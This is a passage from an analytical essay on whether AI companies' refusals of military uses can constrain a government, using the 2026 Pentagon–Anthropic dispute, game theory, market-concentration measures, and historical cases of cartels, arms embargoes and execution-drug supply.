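Companies also differ, and the most willing one matters more than the average. In February 2026 a senior official told Axios that one of Anthropic's three main rivals had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and another source identified it as xAI. The positions of OpenAI and Google were less clear. If three suppliers each refuse with probability 0.9 and the fourth with probability 0.1, the government has a 93% chance of finding one that accepts. If all four refused with the average probability of 0.7, the chance would be 76%.

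The government's odds are worse if it needs two kinds of supplier. Suppose it needs both a model maker and a cloud company, there are four of each, and each company refuses with probability 0.9. Its chance of finding a willing supplier is 34% for either kind alone, but only 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%, for both.

### When refusals move together

The calculation assumes that each company decides independently, but the same events influence all of them. A law banning a particular use would lead every law-abiding supplier to refuse it. Engineers at different AI companies often hold similar views, and Axios reported that the companies might fear staff revolts like the one that led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018.

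Fear of the government, by contrast, discourages suppliers from refusing. One official admitted to Axios that the dispute with Anthropic helped the Pentagon set the tone in its talks with the company's three rivals. Those rivals could later see the consequences of refusing. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing, according to a Reuters report in Federal Times.

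To see how much a shared influence matters, suppose that half the time staff norms dominate and each company refuses with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, fear dominates and each refuses with probability 0.1. Each company still refuses half the time overall. But all four refuse with probability

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.33,

compared with 0.06 if they decide independently.

| Adequate suppliers | Government's chance if decisions are independent | Government's chance with a shared influence |
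|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 78% |

A shared influence makes unanimous refusal much more likely, even if the companies never discuss the matter. It makes unanimous acceptance more likely by the same amount, so the chance that all four accept is also 33%. If the government knows that fear dominates, it can be almost certain of finding a supplier.

The Pentagon's experience in 2026 looks more like the second case, since all eight companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use". This doesn't prove they were afraid, because xAI had apparently accepted similar terms before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, and others may have wanted the work. But a government can frighten a whole industry by punishing one company, which is much faster than changing the views of thousands of engineers.

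### Why market shares are a poor guide

Economists usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. If three suppliers have 90%, 5% and 5% of a market, the index is

90² + 5² + 5² = 8,150.

US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and the Trump administration has kept those guidelines, according to the law firm Vedder. But if the largest of these three suppliers refuses, the government still has the other two.

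The index can also be misleadingly low. Ten suppliers with 10% each give an HHI of 1,000, but if only one of them has a model that can do the forbidden task, its refusal is enough to constrain the government. Regulators use the HHI to help judge whether a merger might weaken competition. It is based on past sales, so it doesn't show which other suppliers could serve a government that has been refused.

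Electricity regulators have a similar problem, because a power company can cause a blackout by withholding supply when the others can't make up the difference. The SEM Committee's *Review of the Market Concentration Model for Determining Directed Contracts Volumes* (2026) proposes that regulators on the island of Ireland replace the HHI with the *residual supplier index*, which is the amount that all suppliers except the largest can produce, divided by total demand. A result below 1 means the others can't meet demand without that supplier. NERA (2026), the consultancy that reviewed the Irish model, notes that the HHI measures only who owns the supply, not whether there is enough of it.

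Regulators can also run the test with several suppliers removed at once. Perkehodstev, Lave and Blumsack warned in *Pivotal Oligopoly in Electricity Markets* (2002) that prices could stay very high when customers depended on a group of two to four companies, even if they could do without any one of them. Removing more suppliers each time shows how many would have to refuse before the rest couldn't meet demand.

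Suppose customers in the 90-5-5 market use 100 units of computing. The leader can supply 90, and each rival currently sells 5 but can supply 15. Without the leader, the index is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3, so the government couldn't move everything. But if the forbidden use needs only 10 units, the rivals can cover it with their 20 spare units. The leader therefore couldn't prevent that use by refusing it alone, although it could cause serious trouble by withdrawing completely.

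A model maker can copy its software almost for free, so its capacity depends mainly on the chips it can use, and chips are scarce on classified networks. A use may be so large that the government needs two suppliers instead of one. If there are four suppliers and each independently refuses with probability 0.9, the government's chance of getting enough capacity then falls from 34% to 5%.

A supplier's power also depends on timing. The SEM Committee says that a large generator has more power in "tight periods", when demand is close to the most the system can supply. A model maker also has more power during a war, or in the months before its rivals get security approval. Both conditions applied to Claude in March 2026.

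### The Pentagon's suppliers before and after May

In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so *n* was 1. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could use a model on those systems for the forbidden purposes only by bringing in another supplier.

By the earlier count, only three of the companies in the May agreements, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, signed mainly as makers of closed frontier models, so the agreements didn't raise *n* to eight. With three suppliers, the government's chance of finding at least one willing to sell would be 27% if each refused with probability 0.9, and 88% at 0.5.

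The true figure is probably higher, because the Pentagon chose companies that had accepted its terms. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the country's AI leadership depends on developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for the department's missions. A company that wanted to keep broad restrictions would have had little reason to expect an agreement.

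Outsiders can't tell exactly what each vendor would refuse. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. OpenAI has published some limits on domestic surveillance, and other companies may have negotiated limits they haven't disclosed.

The number of adequate suppliers also differs between government users, which a single count for the whole government would hide. Federal News Network reported in May that many people across the government considered Anthropic's tools better than its competitors'. Some demanding users may therefore have thought that none of the three was adequate. That month, the NSA appeared to have only one supplier for its most advanced cyber work, while an office that wanted summaries of unclassified reports could choose from several.

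### New suppliers enter the market

When a company refuses to supply a government, the government still has money to spend, and that attracts other suppliers. Reuters' *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) describes small defense start-ups that were suddenly hearing from generals, and from investors who had previously shown no interest.

Smack Technologies, a 19-person company, makes software that cuts months of military planning to about 15 minutes. It gave the Marine Corps a successful prototype in October 2025 and then waited months for a decision. Within weeks of the break with Anthropic, the Marines were asking how quickly Smack could start production in 2026. Reuters calls this an acceleration of more than a year, but it may have been less, because the Marines had budgeted for production in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

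EdgeRunner, the start-up that adapted an OpenAI open-weight model for soldiers, had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract. It signed one within weeks of the dispute becoming public. The military also told the company it could get Impact Level 6 approval within three months, instead of the usual 18 or more. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said he couldn't prove that the dispute had helped but had "a sneaky suspicion it did".

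Both companies benefit from appearing to be in demand, and some of the activity began before the dispute. Defense One reported in March that Smack had raised $32 million to build a "frontier lab for national security", and that the Army was launching Project Aria to develop AI tools for soldiers. Investors and the Army had probably been preparing the funding round and the project for some time. Still, the Space Force contract and the faster approvals came soon after the Pentagon lost its main supplier, and Pentagon leaders were pressing officials to cut delays.

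Neither start-up offered a general replacement for Claude. They could add to the number of suppliers for planning or field work, but the Pentagon still depended on a few large companies for frontier models. Refusing work that needs a frontier model should therefore constrain the Pentagon for longer than refusing simpler work.

New entrants are also less likely to refuse. A start-up that enters the market because others have turned down military work will usually want that work. Suppose four established suppliers each refuse with probability 0.9, and a newcomer refuses with probability 0.2. The newcomer raises the government's chance of finding a willing supplier from 34% to 87%, a larger increase than adding four more established suppliers would bring.

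### Should one company be able to stop a government?

A company that is a government's only adequate supplier has power over the state, and it is an obvious target for pressure.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, considers such power intolerable, although his summary there calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, he imagines a private company that develops nuclear weapons and tries to dictate terms to the US military. He writes that the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". He thinks AI could become powerful enough to limit what the United States can do, as North Korea's nuclear weapons already do, though he accepts that today's models are not that powerful.

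The economics writer Noah Smith is more concerned with who has the right to decide. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he describes the dispute as a power struggle between a corporation and a nation-state, and takes up Thompson's point that voters elect the government but not Anthropic's managers.

Others see a company's ability to refuse as a useful check. The blog Birchtree attacks Thompson for defending a government that forces a private company to do whatever it wants. According to a summary by StationLM, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast offered an example for each side. One was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and didn't report an attack. The other was Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, which shows that a contractor might be able to cut off a military that relies on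 it.

Thompson's prediction only partly fits the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Hegseth did try to punish the company, but the Pentagon expected to replace Claude within six months. The NSA had no ready substitute for Mythos, and in that case the White House allowed an exception and negotiated. A government that destroys its only supplier loses the product, so extreme dependence can protect a company for a while, but it also gives the government a reason to end the dependence, as the White House tried to do with its $9 billion request for chips.

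The argument from democracy is strongest when elected lawmakers have considered a use of AI and allowed it. It is weaker when the law is out of date, as Amodei said of the law on government purchases of personal data. But even then, a company with no competitors could block a use that most voters want, and they couldn't vote its managers out.

The supplier model suggests a partial solution to this dilemma. Suppose each company refuses a harmful use with probability 0.9 and wrongly refuses a legitimate one with probability 0.1. If the companies decide independently, the results are as follows.

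| Adequate suppliers | Chance that a harmful use is blocked | Chance that a legitimate use is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 43% | Almost zero |

When the government has two suppliers instead of one, it is much less exposed to one company's mistakes, and refusals still stop most harmful uses, but with eight suppliers, harmful uses usually go ahead. By this arithmetic, people who want companies to act as a check on the government should prefer a few careful suppliers to a single powerful one.

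The result depends on companies being good at recognizing harm, and people disagree about which uses are harmful. It also assumes that the government does not pressure them. A government with one supplier has to overcome that company's resistance, however strong. With four, it can direct its threats and money at whichever has the most to lose. If just one of the four companies in the example accepted every request, the chance of blocking a harmful use would fall from 66% to zero.

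## Why AI companies find it hard to refuse together

When suppliers decide separately, a government needs only one of them to accept. Companies that object to the same use could avoid this by refusing together. In February 2026, OpenAI said it objected to the same two uses as Anthropic, and Google later said it did too. By the end of April, both had signed contracts for classified work that Anthropic wouldn't sign.

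### A game with two companies

Suppose a government offers a contract worth 10 for a use that two companies both consider harmful. If both supply the government, they get 5 each, and if only one does, it gets all 10. Each company also loses *h* if the use happens, whoever supplies it.

With *h* = 6, the results are as follows, with company A's listed first.

| *h* = 6 | B refuses | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
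| A refuses | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| A supplies | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

Company A does better by supplying the government whether or not Company B does. If B refuses, A gets 4 by supplying and 0 by refusing. If B supplies, A loses 1 by supplying and 6 by refusing. The same is true for B, so both supply and each loses 1, although both would prefer that neither supplied. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep its own. A joint refusal needs enforcement, such as a penalty of 6 for supplying, which would make refusing the better choice whatever the other company does.

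Companies that compete repeatedly could punish each other for giving in. Each might refuse as long as the other does, and supply from then on if the other gives in. A company that gives in gains 4 once and loses 1 on each later contract, so it comes out behind only after more than four later contracts. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies ran for two years, so at that pace the losses would take more than eight years to outweigh the gain.

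Now suppose the companies object much more strongly, with *h* = 15.

| *h* = 15 | B refuses | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −15, −5 |
| A supplies | −5, −15 | −10, −10 |

If B refuses, A prefers to refuse as well, because even the whole contract wouldn't make up for the harm. But if B supplies, the harm happens anyway, so A might as well supply too and take half the money. In this *assurance game*, neither company wants to break a joint refusal, so the refusal can hold without penalties as long as each has good reason to believe that the other will refuse.

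A should refuse if the chance that B refuses is above 5 ÷ (*h* − 5), which is 50% when *h* is 15 and 20% when *h* is 30. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *h* is between 5 and 10, and an assurance game when *h* is above 10. When *h* is below 5, the companies are better off if both supply.

A government can change the game by punishing refusal. Suppose each company that refuses loses 6. With *h* = 15, each company then gets −6 if both refuse, while a company that breaks the joint refusal gets −5. Supplying is again the best choice whatever the other company does, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, even though the companies object to the use as much as before.

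A third company that doesn't mind the use has a similar effect. If it is certain to supply an adequate model, the other two bear the cost *h* whether or not they refuse, so their choice depends only on the money.

### What the companies did in 2026

Elon Musk's xAI was the first to accept the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. On February 23 a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

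OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened talks with the Pentagon on February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. On February 26 he told staff in a memo that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported. The memo also said he still wanted a classified contract.

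He got one the next day. Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own safeguards and wouldn't force it to override a model that refused a task, according to Fortune (2026). In its February 28 post, OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. The amendment on domestic surveillance followed on March 2. Altman later admitted that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff*.

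In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. In late April, it signed a general contract for "any lawful government purpose", which might cover some of the same uses as the weapons work it had turned down.

Employees tried to organize a joint refusal when their managers had not. In an open letter, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI by the evening of February 26. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 10 the letter had nearly 900 signatures and employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's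 hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy.

More than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same red lines as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. In April more than 560 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse classified military work, and news of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon came out hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

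Only a small part of the workforce signed these letters. Google's parent company alone has nearly 200,000 employees, so 900 signatures is less than half of 1%. The share was probably higher among the researchers who build the models, who are the hardest to replace. But Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

### How the contracts compare

The public knows only parts of these contracts. The table compares what the companies and news reports have disclosed with the terms Anthropic wanted.

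| Company | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it sought) | Nearly all military work | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | Mainly the contract itself |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human | OpenAI, by its own account |
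| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Stated opposition to both uses, in wording that critics say isn't binding | Google, but it changes settings at the government's request |
| xAI | "All lawful use" | None made public | Not public |

The difference between OpenAI and Google in the last column comes from Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which called Google's contract more permissive. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to everyone, but the request didn't oblige its rivals to insist on them.

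OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the published contract clause is weaker. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Office of Senator Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, so the clause depends mainly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI says the contract preserves the policies of February 2026 even if the Pentagon later changes them, but the published extract gives no date for "Department policy". OpenAI's cloud-only deployment is probably a stronger barrier than this clause.

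### Which game were they playing?

The staff letter treats the situation as an assurance game. It says the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing where the others stand wouldn't help the companies refuse together.

OpenAI knew where Anthropic stood, because Amodei had publicly refused the day before OpenAI reached its agreement. In a two-company assurance game, OpenAI should then have refused too. But xAI had already accepted, and Altman told staff he expected it to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." OpenAI could reasonably have thought the uses would go ahead without it. This excuse is only partly convincing, since Grok was not seen as a full replacement for Claude and the Pentagon badly needed a stronger model.

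OpenAI would reply that it never supplied AI for the forbidden uses. If its safeguards work as described, it took the permitted business and kept its red lines, so its conduct fits neither game. Outsiders can't check whether the safeguards work, and the loophole Metz described for inadvertently collected data still allows some of what Anthropic feared.

Google's decision is even weaker evidence of which game the companies are in. Two rivals had signed by late April, and in either game a company does best to supply if its rival does. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could point to the other companies' deals and to the legal and business risks of holding out.

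Those risks are the best reason to think the companies faced a prisoner's dilemma by the end of February, whatever they thought of the uses. The blacklisting meant that refusing would hurt a company even if it could count on its rivals to refuse too. The August ruling against the blacklisting might have changed this, but the September ruling left one designation in force, so a company that refuses today can't be sure it won't be punished.

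The government also tried to shape the companies' expectations. In February a senior official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use", but people familiar with the talks said this was far from clear. After the government reached agreements with eight companies in May, officials reportedly hoped these would push Anthropic to give way.

Anthropic kept refusing after its rivals had signed, which neither table predicts. The game leaves out a company's objection to its own participation. If that objection lowers the company's payoff from taking part by more than 5, it refuses even when its refusal prevents nothing. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest suggests that it has a similar objection when the connection to weapons is obvious.

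### The joint statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI did publicly adopt the same restrictions in December 2026. Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

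The incentives favored refusal much more here than in the Pentagon dispute. A company earns little by selling new ways to break encryption, and its own systems depend on that encryption. If the contract in the second table were worth 2 instead of 10, each company would refuse even if it thought the other was only 8% likely to refuse.

The government also wanted restraint, so neither company risked punishment for it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. The government therefore knew what each company could do and could coordinate the companies' response. The White House circulated the joint statement on social media.

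But the companies didn't refuse the government anything in the statement. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, and the restrictions they announced apply to publication and to what their models will help users do. The administration had also asked the companies to pause this research, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. The companies announced no pause in the statement, arguing that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries and that "American labs are not the only research labs". Anthropic and OpenAI could give each other assurances about publication, but they had no assurances from laboratories in China about research.

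### What would make assurance credible

Publishing contracts would be the simplest way to help AI companies refuse together, because each company could see what its rivals had accepted. At present, even the official record is confusing. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document, released under a freedom of information lawsuit, that asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it had rejected the clause. A rival couldn't have told from these documents whether OpenAI had accepted the clause.

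Other important terms remain secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI had no such section, but they didn't include those companies' contracts for classified networks.

Publishing the terms would also not show whether the Pentagon and its vendors follow them. An outside auditor with security clearance could inspect the logs and report only whether a forbidden use had occurred. But the Pentagon would have to agree to the audit, and it objected to Anthropic's restrictions partly because it didn't want companies involved in its decisions. OpenAI's cleared staff may see some of what the Pentagon does, but they can't tell Anthropic or Google about it.

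Rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. OpenAI tested two Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated abuse. Similar tests could show whether a rival's model helps with surveillance. They would be less useful for military versions, which may have looser safeguards and may be off limits to the company doing the testing.

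A shared standard would need to define the forbidden uses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they oppose mass surveillance of Americans, but a company that counts only intentional surveillance can supply work that another would refuse. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials. That group could agree on definitions, but the Pentagon, which is the customer, would run it. If the companies wrote a standard themselves, they would have to consider competition law.

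All these measures help only companies that would rather refuse. A law could bind xAI as well, so it would work even in a prisoner's dilemma. In April, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such a law, although advocates hoped to add some limits to the annual defense bill. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed giving a human operator at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision.

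## Evidence from cartels, arms embargoes and execution drugs

AI companies haven't sold to governments for long enough to show how durable a refusal can be, but there is more evidence from older markets. Cartels hold back supply to raise prices, governments have imposed arms embargoes for decades, and since 2011 drug makers have tried to keep their products from being used in American executions.

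### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to charge more or produce less than they otherwise would. Each member can earn more by secretly undercutting the others, so the cartel has to police its members. Stigler treated this policing as a problem of information in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), because a price cut stops being profitable once the other members discover and match it. If they have a 1% chance of hearing about a cut offered to any one customer, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 such cuts.

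Cheating is therefore safest when there are only a few customers. Stigler calculated how much business a company could take from each rival without arousing suspicion. With three sellers and very loyal customers, the amount was about 11% of average sales in a market of 20 buyers, but only 2% in a market of 400.

Stigler thought cartels would work especially well against governments, because officials who open sealed bids in public show every cartel member what the others charged. But in classified AI contracts, a very large customer keeps the terms secret, so a company that gave up a restriction might go undetected for years.

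Even so, many cartels last. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies that each covered between 23 and 1,348 cartels and found average durations of 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while others survived for decades. Among 50 cartels in 19 industries that scholars had examined closely, the median duration was six years, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. None of these samples is random, because prosecutors chose some of the cartels and historians tend to choose those with interesting records.

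In the 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In two older samples, cheating and disagreement together accounted for 44% and 59% of breakdowns, with no separate figures for each. Successful cartels usually set up ways to monitor their members. Members of a European cardboard cartel, for example, sent their sales and production figures to a Swiss company, which sent back the totals. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2011), a later study of international cartels by the same economists, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, and that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to.

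OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, has an advantage because its members are governments and can bargain openly. Yet it produced more than its quotas allowed 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Its nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, and changes in the quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in their output. The political scientist Jeff Colgan concluded in 2014 that OPEC has "little or no impact" on its members' production. According to a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations, his method could miss a real effect. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) did find an effect. It estimates that OPEC's market power had added at least $105 billion to the world's cost of producing oil since 1970. Countries can exceed their quotas and still produce less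 than they would have without them.

A joint refusal by AI companies would probably be more fragile than a price cartel, unless the companies objected to the government's intended use so strongly that none of them wanted to cheat. A cartel that loses 5% of its market to an outsider can still charge high prices, but a refusal fails as soon as one adequate supplier sells. Cartel members also earn money by keeping their agreement, whereas companies that refuse a government give up money.

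Ease of entry is harder to compare. American salt producers repeatedly tried to form cartels in the nineteenth century, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two because newcomers could easily enter the business. Building a frontier model costs far more than building a saltworks, which should make it harder for new companies to supply what the leading AI companies refuse to. But that barrier doesn't matter for uses that an open-weight model can handle.

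### What UN arms embargoes achieved

In an arms embargo, the suppliers' governments refuse the sale. *United Nations Arms Embargoes* (Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, 2007), published by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI and Uppsala University, examined all 27 mandatory UN embargoes imposed from 1990 to 2006. The target had moved toward what the Security Council demanded in 25% of 127 observations, each covering one year of one embargo. That figure is a share of years, not of embargoes that succeeded, and the embargoes did not necessarily cause the improvement. Seven of the 12 sudden changes of leadership in these countries also came with better behavior.

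Geography mattered more than the Security Council's monitoring. The share of years with improvement rose to 36% when the target had few borders open to smuggling, but was only 24% when the UN had special monitoring in place.

How much an arms embargo reduced supplies depended heavily on what the target already had. Yugoslavia had weapons factories and large stockpiles, so it armed itself and even supplied other countries under embargo. The armed groups in Liberia's first civil war had little ammunition and needed regular shipments. They held peace talks when supplies ran short and went back to fighting when shipments resumed.

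Governments that join an embargo mostly restrict their own arms exports, even without costly enforcement. Much of the weaponry that still gets through comes from brokers, smugglers and neighboring states that want one side to win.

A copy of an AI model is more like Yugoslavia's factories than Liberia's ammunition, because running it doesn't consume it. Models are also much easier to smuggle than rifles. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send a 1,000-gigabyte model, the size of Kimi K2, across a border in a little over two hours.

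### South Africa builds its own weapons

The UN arms embargo on South Africa lasted three decades. In August 1963 the Security Council asked all countries to stop selling arms to the apartheid government, but compliance was voluntary. The United States largely stopped, as did Britain from 1964. France kept selling fighter aircraft, helicopters and submarines and became South Africa's main supplier, and its sales alone were enough to weaken the embargo for 14 years.

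In November 1977, after the Soweto uprising and the death of the activist Steve Biko in police custody, the UN Security Council made its arms embargo on South Africa mandatory. France then canceled the delivery of two submarines and two small warships.

By then South Africa had had 14 years to prepare. In 1968 it set up a state arms maker, later known as Armscor. It bought finished weapons as well as licenses to build foreign designs. Armscor and its subsidiaries eventually employed more than 20,000 people.

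| Equipment | What Armscor managed |
|---|---|
| Rifles, ammunition and armored vehicles | Made at home, some from foreign designs |
| Long-range artillery | The G5 gun, with technology supplied illegally by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull |
| Missile boats | Built in Durban from an Israeli design |
| Fighter aircraft | Rebuilt its old French Mirages with Israeli help; canceled its own new fighter in 1991 |
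| Submarines | Kept three French boats in service without building new ones |
| Long-range maritime patrol aircraft | No comparable replacement after the last ones retired in 1984 |

People still disagree about whether the embargo worked. Critics point out that South Africa kept fighting in Angola and Namibia, and that Armscor began exporting weapons, including G5 guns to Iraq. They argue that the embargo mostly created a new arms industry. Defenders reply that South Africa paid far more for its weapons and never replaced its best aircraft. By 1988 Cuban pilots in newer Soviet fighters were challenging South Africa over southern Angola, and its commanders hesitated to risk planes they couldn't replace. That December it signed an agreement that led to Namibia's independence.

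The cost of the war, white casualties and financial sanctions were among the other pressures that led to that agreement. The embargo's effect on equipment is clearer than its effect on policy. It barely limited what South Africa could do with rifles and armored vehicles, but it seriously limited operations that needed modern aircraft. Similarly, a refusal by the leading AI companies would probably constrain advanced cyber operations much more than record matching.

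But a government today could replace most AI models within months, while Armscor needed years to set up a production line. South Africa also had no power over the governments that refused it, whereas the US government can punish an American company, as it did Anthropic.

### Drug makers refuse to supply executions

Execution drugs are a closer comparison, because private companies refused to supply governments for a use that was legal. In 2010 most American states with the death penalty used sodium thiopental, an anesthetic, as the first drug in a lethal injection. Hospira, its only American maker, planned to move production to a plant in Italy, but the Italian authorities insisted that none of the drug be used in executions. Hospira couldn't guarantee this, so in January 2011 it stopped making the drug.

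Several US states had already bought thiopental for executions from a small London wholesaler. Britain banned exports for this purpose, and in March 2011 federal agents seized Georgia's supply.

States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. The only approved injectable version came from the Danish company Lundbeck, which wanted hospitals to keep getting it for patients with severe epilepsy. In July 2011 Lundbeck began selling it through a single specialty pharmacy that reviewed every order, turned away prisons in states that carried out executions and made buyers promise not to resell it. When Lundbeck sold the drug to another company, it required that company to keep these controls. In December 2011 the European Union backed the controls with a law requiring exporters to get permission before shipping thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs that could be used in executions.

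In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, put similar restrictions on seven drugs. More than 20 American and European companies had already done so. According to the campaign group Reprieve, no company with federal approval to make a potential execution drug now sold it for that purpose.

By the earlier formula, if 20 companies decide independently and each refuses with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them refuse is only 12%. The drug makers didn't decide independently, because medical ethics, European law and the same campaigners influenced all of them. They also had very little revenue to lose. Texas officials said in 2011 that the drugs for one execution cost about $1,300, so all 43 American executions that year would have brought the industry about $56,000. By contrast, the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

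### How the states got around them

Many states turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and can make pentobarbital from its raw ingredient. South Dakota used a compounded version in 2012, and Texas followed in 2013 when its stock of the commercial drug ran out. These pharmacies were small and vulnerable to publicity. One near Houston asked Texas to return its drugs after journalists named it, and another in Tulsa agreed not to supply the drug for a Missouri execution after the prisoner sued.

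States responded by making suppliers' names secret. South Carolina, which hadn't executed anyone since 2011, passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital within months and resumed executions in September 2024. Alabama has never fully disclosed its execution procedure or openly answered questions about where it gets its materials, according to The Intercept (2025).

The drugs were expensive even with secrecy. In 2025 Indiana's governor said a dose of pentobarbital could cost up to $300,000 and that the state had let $600,000 worth expire, but Indiana kept buying it. In November 2026 the state went ahead with an execution after a group of lawmakers asked for a delay because of concerns about the supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys and State Lawmakers* (2026).

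Other states changed drugs. In 2013, Florida began using midazolam, a sedative that many doctors consider too weak for the purpose. The Supreme Court allowed its use in 2015, a year after Arizona had taken nearly two hours to execute Joseph Wood with midazolam and a painkiller. A worse substitute may harm the person the refusal was meant to protect, as may happen when a government replaces an AI model with a less accurate one.

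A few states stopped using drugs for some executions. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Louisiana followed in March 2025 with its first execution in 15 years. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes that gap to the state's inability to get drugs. Also in March 2025, South Carolina used a firing squad. Three large gas companies said they wouldn't supply nitrogen for executions, but nitrogen makes up 78% of the air and has many industrial suppliers. Alabama's nitrogen execution of Anthony Boyd in October 2025 took almost 40 minutes.

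These workarounds took states years to develop, partly because drugs run out and expire. A government can copy an open-weight model as often as it likes, and it doesn't need a secret supplier to get one.

### Did the refusals reduce executions?

The number of executions in the United States fell for several years after Hospira's exit and then rose.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
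|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026, to November 19 | about 39 |

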